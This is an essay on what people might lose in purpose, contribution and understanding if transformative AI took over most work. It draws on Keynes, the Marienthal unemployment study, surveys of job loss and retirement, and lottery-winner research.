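# Meaning, contribution and understanding after transformative AI

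## The three things people could lose besides income

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most writing about its effect on ordinary people is about income, meaning who will still earn a wage and, if few people do, who will share in the wealth. A smaller body of work in economics, psychology and philosophy is about what people would still lack if the income problem were solved and machines did most work better than people can. People might lack purpose, an aim that organises what they do over time. They might have no way to contribute by doing something that benefits others. And they might no longer understand what goes on around them, because machines produce the results and make the decisions.

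At a Stanford conference in September 2025, the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked their colleagues to assume that transformative AI already existed and to work out what would follow. As they recount in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, one picture they offered came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a data center", with millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. One is human wellbeing, and the others are economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information flows, safety risks and the dynamics of the transition. The research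 is young, and of the sixteen papers in the conference volume, only Betsey Stevenson's has meaning as its main subject.

By December 2026 AI had not changed the economy on that scale. The best systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a survey for Elon University, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) in the previous week. Employment had changed much less. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) put job losses at about 3% of workers and the share who had landed roles created by AI at 6%, based on a US poll of 1,250 employed adults. The poll missed anyone who had lost a job and not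 found another, so the true share of losses is probably somewhat higher.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes asked how people would live a hundred years later. He had presented the argument to several small societies in 1928, and he expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, after the Depression had begun.

Keynes's case rests largely on compound interest. He reckoned that if capital grows by 2% a year, the world will have seven and a half times as much of it after a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high by 2030, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He granted that the needs people feel because they want to stand above their neighbours have no limit,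 but he thought the needs they feel whatever their neighbours have could be met. He concluded that, without major wars or a large rise in population, the struggle for subsistence might be over, or nearly over, within a hundred years.

The prospect made him uneasy. He thought evolution had given people their deepest impulses to solve the economic problem, and that once it was solved mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence was thin. He cited the bored wives of well-to-do men, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed to live well without duties or ties.

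The fifteen-hour week, which Keynes proposes in this part of the essay, is closer to a remedy than a forecast. He thought that for many ages to come people would need some work to be contented, and he suggested sharing out whatever was left in three-hour shifts, which might "put off the problem for a great while". The fifteen-hour week is often presented instead as a forecast of how little work production would require, as in *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary.

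Keynes's forecast about wealth has held up well, since output per head in Britain and the United States has risen by roughly the multiple he named. But working hours have not fallen as far as he predicted. A full-time job in most rich countries still takes 35 to 40 hours a week, and *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, a 2024 Project Syndicate commentary by the economist Kaushik Basu, calls the prediction of leisure "far off the mark". The 2012 commentary attributes this to distribution, because hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Keynes's own exception suggests another explanation. If people work partly for their position relative to others, extra output cannot satisfy them, because everyone else has more too. The mass leisure he dreaded never arrived, so the failure of the fifteen-hour week is no evidence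 about whether he was right to dread it.

AI also upsets one of Keynes's premises. He had farming, mining and manufacture in mind, and thought they might soon need only a quarter of the usual human effort. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' ratings of satisfaction and meaning in 417 occupations with two estimates of how far machines could take over each occupation. On the 2013 estimate, the most automatable jobs tended to be the least satisfying. On the 2023 estimate, which takes in language models, the relationship weakens or even reverses, and teachers, therapists and senior executives are among those exposed. The idea that machines will take the drudgery first has therefore lost much of its support. Exposed jobs won't necessarily be replaced, though, because a machine may be able to do a therapist's tasks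 and patients may still not want it.

### Purpose, contribution and understanding

Keynes wrote mainly about purpose. He treated contribution as a separate matter when he remarked that it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue them for oneself. He did not discuss understanding, because he imagined abundance but not machines that think. Discussions of AI often call all three "meaning", so an invented example helps to distinguish them.

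Dorota translates between Polish and English. An AI system now translates better than she does, and she keeps her full income.

Suppose a hospital still rings an interpreter twice a month, when an elderly patient speaks a mountain dialect that the AI system handles badly. Without her, the doctors would get the patient's history wrong. She contributes and understands exactly what she is doing. But two calls a month are not enough to organise her life around, and she is not working towards anything else, so she has lost only her purpose.

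Suppose that she spends ten years on a new English version of a long Polish novel. She has an aim, and she can explain every choice of word. In a few minutes, the system can produce a version that readers prefer, so nobody would miss hers. She has lost contribution in the strict sense of a benefit that would be missing without her. In a looser sense she may still contribute, because a reader who picks up her version and enjoys it has gained something from her, even though that reader would have enjoyed the system's version at least as much.

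Or suppose she runs the interpreting service at a clinic for refugees. Patients talk because she is in the room, and her plans for the service will keep her busy for years. The system works in forty languages, of which she reads three, and she cannot follow how it chooses its wording. When it describes a pain as burning rather than stabbing, she signs the record without knowing why it chose that word. She still has a purpose and contributes to the clinic, but she has lost understanding. The three losses are distinct, but one can lead to another. If she cannot tell a good translation from a bad one, she cannot catch a harmful one, so she may also contribute less.

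Meaning is a broader term. It can refer to a person's feeling that their life matters and makes sense, or to whether it actually does, and philosophers dispute which counts. Suppose an agency, out of kindness, keeps sending Dorota manuals to translate, praises her translations and then deletes them. She feels as useful as ever, and a questionnaire would measure only that feeling. If meaning is a feeling, her life lacks none of it, at least until she finds out, but if it is a fact about her life, much of it may already be missing.

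### How researchers measure wellbeing

Questionnaires are nonetheless the main source of evidence on how people fare with and without work, and the results depend on the questions used. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI developer Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of wellbeing that matter here. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides its survey guidelines along the same lines. The sample questions below are shortened from ones that the UK's Office for National Statistics asks people to answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

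| Measure | What it captures | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Affective wellbeing | How good or bad people feel from moment to moment | How happy did you feel yesterday? |
| Evaluative wellbeing | How satisfied people are with their life as a whole | How satisfied are you with your life nowadays? |
| Eudaimonic wellbeing | Purpose, growth and the use of one's abilities | How worthwhile are the things you do in your life? |

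The answers can differ. Dorota might have pleasant days working on her novel and think the work worthwhile, yet still rate her life as a disappointment, because evaluative questions lead people to compare their circumstances with their own standards. Similarly, losing a job lowers people's satisfaction with life, but Chan and colleagues report that their daily mood often stays stable. A claim about whether people are happy without work therefore means little unless we know which question the researchers asked.

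The eudaimonic question comes closest to measuring purpose, but it has the patchiest data. What Works Wellbeing, a British research body, notes that fewer countries measure this kind of wellbeing and that some collect data only on related ideas such as autonomy or optimism. These surveys measure contribution only through people's own impressions of it, and none of the three questions covers whether people understand the world they live in.

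### What the public expects

Chan and colleagues cite a US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reported the poll in a December 2025 post, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Blue Rose Research had asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them did. Respondents also preferred a government job guarantee to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

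The pollster, Blue Rose Research, has a political side. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, attacked a later Blue Rose report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. The criticism has some basis, because Blue Rose's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) closes by comparing videos on how much they increase support for Democrats. The firm's question wording therefore deserves close scrutiny, but its politics are a weak reason to reject the 67%, because researchers at Elon University have since found much the same using their own questions.

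*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (October 2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that 65% of US adults agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. Among workers, 70% called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them, so the May 2026 survey by Rainie and Anderson, which made 1,505 adults choose between two opposed statements, is better evidence of what they believe. In that survey, 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, and the other 36% chose the statement that freedom from routine tasks would let people find greater purpose.

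Evidence from outside the United States is more limited. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. In it, 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. Two-thirds said their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 27% said it met their own definition of a good job. The respondents came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35, so the sample isn't representative of any country's population.

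Worry about jobs themselves is also rising in the United States. In a Gallup poll, 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The Pew Research Center reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is growing among the young (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In a survey of over 7,300 adults, people expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

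The polls are less informative about understanding. Rainie and Anderson found that 55% of adults were not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. People were much more positive about themselves. Among users of language models, 42% said that AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% that it had worsened it, and only 5% said they often felt useless when they thought about AI. These answers are hard to interpret because people are poor judges of their own reasoning, and 39% of the same users said they had become too dependent on the models for answers.

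A similar gap appears when people answer questions about their own job rather than about what people in general need. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued it for its own sake, 23% for the company of others and 17% for status. Yet a majority said they would leave if guaranteed their current salary, while a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it. Those who would leave may expect to find elsewhere what their job now gives them, or they may underrate what they would miss, and we can't tell which from a hypothetical offer.

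## What losing paid work does to people

Researchers can learn what people would miss about paid work by studying those who have already lost their jobs. The best-known study of this kind dates from the Great Depression, and much of the later theory builds on it.

### An Austrian village without work

Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people south-east of Vienna, had grown up around a single textile factory. The factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later only about one family in five had a member in regular work, and the typical household lived on roughly a quarter of a normal wage.

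*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in German in 1933, was an attempt to combine statistics with close knowledge of daily life. Between December 1931 and May 1932, their team of ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village of Marienthal. They opened a file on each of the 478 families, took down the life histories of 62 people and had 80 people fill in a timetable of a single day. Forty families wrote down every meal for a week. The team also went through records kept for other purposes, such as library loans, newspaper subscriptions and the accounts of the co-operative shop.

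No one on the team was to be only an observer, so they handed out clothes, held free medical consultations and taught pattern design. This work also gave them some leverage. Lazarsfeld (1932) recalls in *An unemployed village* that the women loved the sewing class but disliked keeping household accounts, and that after a while the team continued the class only for women who promised to keep the accounts.

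Late in their stay, the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so they hid at a window and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men who came by around noon, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. Most men had also stopped carrying a watch. When the men filled in timetables of their day, they could account for little beyond getting up, eating and going to bed. A 33-year-old man wrote only "in the meantime midday comes around" for one hour of his morning, and gave another hour to a walk home of about 300 yards.

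The women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had a household to run, on far less money. Jahoda and colleagues called them unpaid rather than unemployed, and found no sign that they had lost their sense of time. Many still wanted to return to the factory, although working there had meant doing the housework late into the night. A 29-year-old woman said money was only part of the reason: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

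Civic life shrank even where taking part cost almost nothing. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had recently taken over another village's books. The Social Democrats' main newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers in three years despite a special rate for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics lost 27%, though it cost more than twice the special rate. Clubs cut their fees to a nominal sum and still lost members. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its membership and the glee club lost 62%. But the cremation society grew by 19%, because membership spared a family the cost of a funeral.

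The team found mostly resignation, whereas many political activists had expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. The historian Clavey (2019) places the study within Austrian Marxist debates about the prospects of the working class. The researchers therefore had little political reason to want this result, which makes it somewhat more credible.

The study has weaknesses, though. In his foreword to the 1971 English edition, Lazarsfeld called parts of the approach "very naive" and admitted that the sampling had probably never been very good. The decline also wasn't uniform. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people were alarmed, and ten in 1930.

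A bigger difficulty is that the villagers lost their work and most of their income together, so poverty might explain much of what the team saw. The researchers sorted families by attitude, and attitude closely tracked income. Families they called "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per head (counting each child as less than one adult), "resigned" families had 30, and "apathetic" families had 19. A few schillings determined whether a child had shoes to wear to school.

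### Latent benefits or lost income

In the early 1980s Jahoda turned the lessons of Marienthal into a general theory. People take a job to earn a living, which she called its manifest purpose. The job also has five latent benefits, which workers get without planning for them: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and collective purpose, meaning goals that reach beyond their own. A factory shift, for example, sets when people get up, even if they are bad at organising their day. People who lose their jobs have to create that structure themselves. Jahoda thought the loss of the latent benefits was the main cause of their distress.

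The psychologist David Fryer thought lack of money was the main cause. On his account, financial strain limits what people can do and stops them planning ahead, and the resulting loss of control over their future causes the psychological harm. He would attribute the sparse timetables from Marienthal to poverty, because a man who can't afford a train ticket, a newspaper or a pair of shoes has very little to put in one.

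Whether Fryer or Jahoda is right matters a great deal for a rich society with little work to offer. If Fryer is right, Dorota, the translator who keeps her full income after an AI system surpasses her, has little to fear as long as she can count on that income continuing. On Jahoda's theory, the money protects her from only part of the harm.

Creed and Macintyre compared Jahoda's and Fryer's theories in a study of unemployed people in Australia. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the strongest single predictor of wellbeing, which favours Fryer's theory. Three of Jahoda's five benefits also predicted wellbeing, so neither theory was enough alone.

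| Latent benefit | How a job can supply it | Predicted wellbeing in the Australian study? |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Fixed hours divide up the day and the week | Yes |
| Social contact | Work brings people together outside the family | No |
| Status and identity | An occupation gives a person a recognised place | Yes |
| Regular activity | There is something to do each day | No |
| Collective purpose | People work towards goals they share with others | Yes |

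The study looked at people at one point in time, so it can't show whether a lack of daily structure makes people miserable or misery leads them to stop structuring their days. Everyone in it was also unemployed, so it helps explain why some jobless people fare worse than others but is weaker evidence about the gap between them and people with jobs.

Jahoda's theory does better on that gap. The meta-analysis *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, by Paul, Scholl and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies and found that employed people reported more of all five benefits than unemployed people. The theory predicts this, though the finding doesn't by itself show that the missing benefits cause the distress.

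Social contact is the most doubtful item on Jahoda's list. In the European surveys that Chan and colleagues review, unemployed people don't necessarily see less of friends and family, and some see more of them. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, largely because they are short of money. They also tend to mix with other jobless people, possibly to avoid stigma. The women of Marienthal did miss the company at the factory, but perhaps they missed having a circle wider than the household, which a count of social contacts wouldn't measure.

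### Whether job loss causes the harm

Unemployed people have worse mental health on average than people with jobs, but some of them may have lost their jobs because they were already unwell. Studying plant closures reduces this problem, because when a whole factory shuts, healthy and unhealthy workers alike lose their jobs.

The harm looks smaller in closure studies but doesn't disappear. A German slide presentation, *Jahodas Modell der latenten Deprivation*, puts the average effect at 0.38 standard deviations in closure studies and 0.52 in other studies. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) If the two sets of studies are otherwise comparable, prior differences between people account for around a quarter of the gap found in the other studies.

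In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues describe, losing a job through a plant closure raised mortality by 79% in the year it happened. Twenty years later, mortality was still 11% higher than it would otherwise have been. Job loss also raised the risk of suicide, and of dying from, or being hospitalized for, alcohol-related disease, mental illness and traffic accidents. These are relative increases, and the absolute risk for people of working age is low. If 2 in 1,000 would ordinarily die in a given year, for instance, a 79% rise would bring that to about 3.6.

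Denmark's generous welfare state protected displaced workers far better than the villagers of Marienthal had been, which makes it harder to blame poverty for all the harm they suffered. But a closure still takes away a job and a wage together, and benefits rarely replace the whole wage, so the Danish figures can't settle the argument between Jahoda and Fryer.

A cleaner comparison gives some people paid work and others only cash, as Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra (2022) did in a Rohingya refugee camp. If a job helps only through its wage, the same money without the job should help as much. Most researchers can't run such an experiment, so they adjust for income. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) reports that in such studies unemployed people's wellbeing still falls substantially after the adjustment. Susskind, an economist, also warns that many studies of work and meaning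 use unrepresentative samples and read too much into simple correlations. Adjusting for income also doesn't fully remove Fryer's worry, because two people with the same income this month may have very different reasons to fear next year.

Researchers also disagree about how long the harm lasts. Several studies have found that people remain psychologically worse off even after they find another job, an effect known as scarring, and that it may be worst for those who were unemployed when young. A recent American study with updated methods cast doubt on this, but a later German study applied the same methods and found that the harm lasted at least five years after people returned to work. Since the methods were the same, the disagreement probably has more to do with the countries or the people sampled. If scarring does occur, even a short period of mass layoffs caused by AI could do lasting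 harm, including to people who quickly found new jobs.

### Why mood holds up when satisfaction falls

Chan and colleagues attribute the stable daily mood of many unemployed people to a "time-composition effect". Many people don't much enjoy working, and those without a job can spend that time on things they like better.

Suppose, for example, that an employed woman spends eight hours at work, where her mood averages 5 out of 10, and eight waking hours on other things, where it averages 7. Her mood for the day averages 6. Now suppose that an unemployed woman spends all sixteen waking hours on other things and her mood also averages 6. She enjoys her free time less than the employed woman does, and their daily averages match only because she has no working hours to lower hers. A stable average mood after job loss can therefore hide a drop in how much people enjoy their free time.

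Life satisfaction falls because people judge their life against their own standards, and in most places those standards include having a job. Chan and colleagues note that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. At that point, nobody expects them to work any more. This suggests that a good part of the harm comes from falling short of a social norm, rather than from lost income or an empty timetable.

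The harm goes beyond how people judge themselves. Mortality went up after job loss in Denmark, and other studies have found higher levels of stress markers, such as the hormone cortisol, in people who lost their jobs.

### Which tasks AI is taking

People can also lose some of the benefits of work without losing their jobs. A job consists of many tasks, and people care about some of them far more than others. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording vital signs much less so. Her job would improve if AI took over the record-keeping, but if it took over the diagnosis, she might work the same hours for the same pay in a worse job.

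O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs exposed to recent AI are no longer mainly the unsatisfying ones, which is one reason to worry. Their comparison treated each occupation as a unit, while *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at single tasks. In that study, 202 American workers rated tasks they knew well from their own occupations, 171 tasks in all, on 33 questions, including whether a task felt pointless, how much freedom it allowed and whether it made them happy.

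To cover more of the economy, the researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They used a patent-based index to identify the tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up, and compared 3,179 of these with 2,349 less exposed tasks, all of them computer work. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while the less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, relationship building and social connection.

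The study does not support the common idea that machines take the dull work and leave people the interesting part, but its evidence for the opposite is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers used only the ratings by human workers, six of the seven differences held up, but the one for creativity did not. They also counted a gap of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale as large enough to report, although they found larger gaps within some sectors. The direct measure of whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile was not among the seven that differed. The safest reading is that tasks people enjoy and control are at least as exposed to AI as tasks they don't, and that exposed tasks are no less meaningful to them on the whole.

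Workers' preferences about which tasks AI should take are much clearer. Ghia and colleagues used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, and scored how pointless each task felt on a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them think are worthless. Workers' wish to hand a task over to AI rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in how pointless it felt. Workers also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks. They found tasks such as processing loan applications pointless, but not tasks such as planning fundraising events.

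Workers don't usually make that choice, though. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams decide which tasks to automate, often under pressure to cut costs. They think the central risk is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment. Their survey can't confirm this forecast, because they measured what AI could do and didn't follow workers through a change in their jobs. Exposure to AI can also mean that a tool helps with a task and leaves the worker in charge of it.

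The tasks that remain may not be good ones. Susskind notes that much hard-to-automate work is in low-paid, insecure service jobs, and that employers use new technology to watch workers more closely and call them in at short notice. Such jobs still structure people's time and give them social contact, but may offer little status or sense of purpose.

### If everyone lost work together

Nearly all the evidence on unemployment comes from places where most adults work, so people who lost their jobs did so while most of their neighbours kept theirs. Susskind argues that we can't assume the same effects in a society where most adults have no job. People may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time on, which at present is work. He points out that some ancient Greek writers thought manual work was degrading and that, according to Aristotle, Thebes barred men from office until they had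 stayed out of trade for ten years.

Even now, work matters less as a source of meaning than the polls about purpose and dignity suggest. Susskind cites a survey of seventeen advanced economies that asked people to describe in their own words what gave their life meaning. Only 25% mentioned their occupation or career. Still, people who don't mention their job when asked may notice what it gave them after losing it, as some of the women in Marienthal did.

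Marienthal is the closest thing to a test of shared job loss, because almost the whole village lost work at once. Jahoda and colleagues thought this had made unemployment easier to bear. They saw none of the extreme symptoms that others had reported among German vagrants, and hostility between political parties had died down, perhaps because everyone shared the same fate. They suspected that where only some people are out of work, despair sets in at a higher level of income. Even so, the village became resigned, and the men still had nothing to do in the mornings.

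Unlike people in a rich, automated society, the villagers were poor and lived in a country where work was still normal, and they had hoped to return to it. We don't know how they would have fared on full pay in a world where nobody expected a job. The evidence from closures does include people with decent benefits, but hardly anyone whose neighbours had all lost their jobs too.

A German survey may help show which of Jahoda's five benefits depend on what other people are doing. *The need for work* compared employees with unemployed people, students, homemakers and retirees in a representative sample of 998 people. Employees, including unskilled manual workers, reported more time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity than any of the groups without a job. But students, homemakers and retirees reported about as much status as employees did, and only the unemployed reported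 less.

Status therefore seems to depend less on whether people have a job than on whether they are expected to have one. If that also holds in a society where nobody is expected to have a job, people there might be spared much of the shame of unemployment. They would still need another source of structure for their time and of shared purpose.

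## How people live well without needing a job

Many people already live without needing a wage, and some of them do well. Chan and colleagues compared retirees, lottery winners, people whose spouses support them, and citizens of the Gulf states, where governments have long provided comfortable jobs. They concluded that people do better without ordinary work if they chose that life and keep some control over it, if they find the benefits of a job other than pay elsewhere, and if the people around them don't expect them to work.

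### Retirement

In large US surveys, more than 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. A study by Wang, which Chan and colleagues describe, followed people as they stopped working. About 70% showed little change in wellbeing, about 25% had a decline and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often because they had left a stressful or unhappy job. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. But the sample included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it missed anyone who declined and died sooner.

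Between 20% and 30% of workers feel that poor health, a layoff or a relative's need for care forced them to retire. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for health, income and the kind of job they had. Many of them may fit the pattern in Wang's study of getting worse and then recovering, though the figures come from different research.

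This pattern fits the idea that choice matters, but it has other possible explanations. Surveys measure health roughly, so even after the adjustment for health, a man who retired because of a bad back may be unhappy because of his back. Unhappy retirees may also be more likely to remember their retirement as forced. If choice does matter, that is bad news for Dorota the translator, whose position resembles forced retirement on full pay.

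People who retire happily may still lose some mental sharpness. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different retirement policies and found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability. Later studies in the United States and Britain found the same effect. Individuals don't set their country's pension rules, so it is hard to argue that these people retired early because their minds were already failing. But the evidence comes from older workers, and we don't know whether someone who stopped working at 40 would decline similarly.

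On average, people's sense of purpose falls slightly when they retire, but it often rises among those who leave low-status or physically demanding jobs with little freedom. So whether a person loses purpose by leaving work depends a good deal on the job.

### Lottery winners

A large enough lottery prize lets people stop working at any age, but in several American and Swedish studies between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, too little for a young winner to live on for life, so many of the Swedes probably still needed a wage. Needing the money is a less likely explanation in one of the American studies, where the average prize was $7.2 million and those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

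By contrast, most workers in Jacobs's survey predicted that they would leave their jobs if their salary were guaranteed. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but what people do with real money is better evidence than what they say they would do.

Many Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Winners were more likely to stay in their jobs if work was central to their identity or their job was already rewarding. Older winners were more likely to retire.

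Those who stayed in their jobs had workplaces that still needed them, and most of their friends were probably at work during the day too. Their decision shows that people value more about a job than the pay, but it isn't evidence of whether they would have gone back to a job that a machine could do better.

### Depending on a spouse or a government

Mothers' wellbeing also seems to depend less on whether they have a job than on whether they have the arrangement they want. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, the mothers coping worst were those who stayed at home but wanted to work. Mothers who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home were doing better.

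Living on a partner's income can suit a woman at 30 but make it hard for her to leave the relationship at 55. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage, but having a job doesn't make happily married women more likely to divorce. When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%. Women have more often given up years of paid work to raise children, and they can't easily make up the lost earnings.

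A whole population can depend on its government in a similar way. In 2001 most Gulf states employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and in the United Arab Emirates the share reached 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. Many young people in the Gulf have preferred to stay unemployed while they wait for a government job.

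These jobs paid better, were more secure and had lighter workloads than private ones, so we can't tell how much of the happiness came from having a job to go to. They still suggest that a job can support wellbeing even when a government provides it partly to share out national wealth.

The arrangement became fragile after the oil price crashed in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private companies, but people used to public salaries were reluctant to accept private ones. When states cut subsidies on necessities and the public objected, the authorities often responded by restricting civic life and increasing repression. A population living on wealth from AI might face the same problem if it had no labour to withhold and the state controlled the payments.

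### What other people expect

The evidence that social norms matter is stronger than the evidence on choice. In a study across Europe, unemployed people's depression fell by 23% once they passed their country's early retirement age, although their benefits didn't increase significantly and they didn't socialise more. The law sets that age, so differences between the kinds of people who retire can't easily explain the result.

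Unemployment is also less distressing when it is common. In a British study, unemployed people were in better psychological health if their partner, other adults in their household, or many people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. Jahoda and her colleagues had a similar impression of the villagers of Marienthal, who seemed to find unemployment easier to bear because it was shared. But losing a job raises mortality more where local unemployment is high, so being unemployed alongside others seems to protect people's mood better than their health.

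Benefits matter as well as norms. Job losses from plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. American workers with savings coped better than those without, but wealth made no such difference in Europe, presumably because the state provided more of what savings would have paid for. Different attitudes to work could also explain part of the gap between Europe and the United States, but even among American states, suicide risk rose less with unemployment where benefits were more generous.

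Retirees may be a poor guide to a society in which nobody works. People respect retirees' leisure partly because they see it as a reward for decades of work, which a generation that had never worked couldn't claim. Chan and colleagues expect norms to shift if the whole of society stops working, but think the old ones will persist for some time, especially if AI takes some people's jobs and leaves their neighbours employed.

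### Why higher incomes may not add meaning

Transformative AI could make people much richer, which would probably make them more satisfied. Life satisfaction rises with income both within and between countries, as the economist Betsey Stevenson shows in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks). It rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year adds roughly as much satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $100,000. A society therefore gains more satisfaction if the new wealth reaches the poor.

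When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their life had "an important purpose or meaning", people in poor countries were more likely to say yes than people in rich countries. The psychologists Oishi and Diener found that this difference disappeared once they took religiosity into account. Other measures related to eudaimonic wellbeing, such as whether people had done something interesting the day before, showed little relationship with national income.

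The economist Ioana Marinescu points out in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that these comparisons are correlations, and that something about rich countries other than their wealth may be responsible. The comparisons therefore don't show that wealth destroys meaning. Religion is the obvious alternative explanation. But if growth itself makes people less religious, it may reduce meaning indirectly, and adjusting for religiosity would hide that effect.

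In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people how much *ikigai* they felt, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Richer people reported somewhat more of it, but income was more closely linked to life satisfaction than to ikigai. Volunteering and taking part in the community were much more closely linked to ikigai than income was. This too is a correlation, and people who already find life worthwhile may be more inclined to join things.

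Stevenson concludes that extra income can't be relied on to make up for a loss of meaning. Her data support this, but they don't show how much meaning people would lose if they stopped working, because most people in all these countries still have to work.

### When machines took over the housework

Stevenson's second argument draws on the experience of American housewives, who saw machines take over much of their work. They once washed clothes by hand, beat rugs on a line and cooked from raw ingredients. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food could have freed much of their time, but at first they mostly raised standards. Families came to expect whiter shirts, cleaner floors and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers combined did by the early 2010s.

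Stevenson thinks many women then faced a "meaning gap", because they were as busy as ever with work that no longer seemed necessary. The writer Betty Friedan had described this in 1963 as "the problem that has no name". She wanted women to use household machines to free themselves for education, public life, creative work and paid jobs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century.

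The comparison with AI is useful but limited. Stevenson relies on Friedan for the claim that housewives were unhappy and gives no figures on how common this was. Laws and customs also shut women out of much of public life, so household machines were not the only cause. Her account of rising standards is more convincing, and she expects AI to raise standards in offices too at first, with employers demanding more polished work in less time.

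Many housewives could also leave that role for paid work, but people might not have that option if machines did most paid work as well. Even at the time, the feminist writer Germaine Greer doubted that a career should become the new measure of a woman's worth. She said she hadn't fought to free women from vacuum cleaners so that they could sit on the board of Hoover. Marinescu notes that women's life satisfaction has fallen in recent decades, both among mothers with jobs and among mothers at home. She suggests that society had begun to expect both a successful career and a successful family, which would have given women a new way to fall short.

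### Guaranteed jobs

If people need what a job provides, a government could guarantee everyone a job. Ninety years after the factory closed, Austria's public employment service tried this in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

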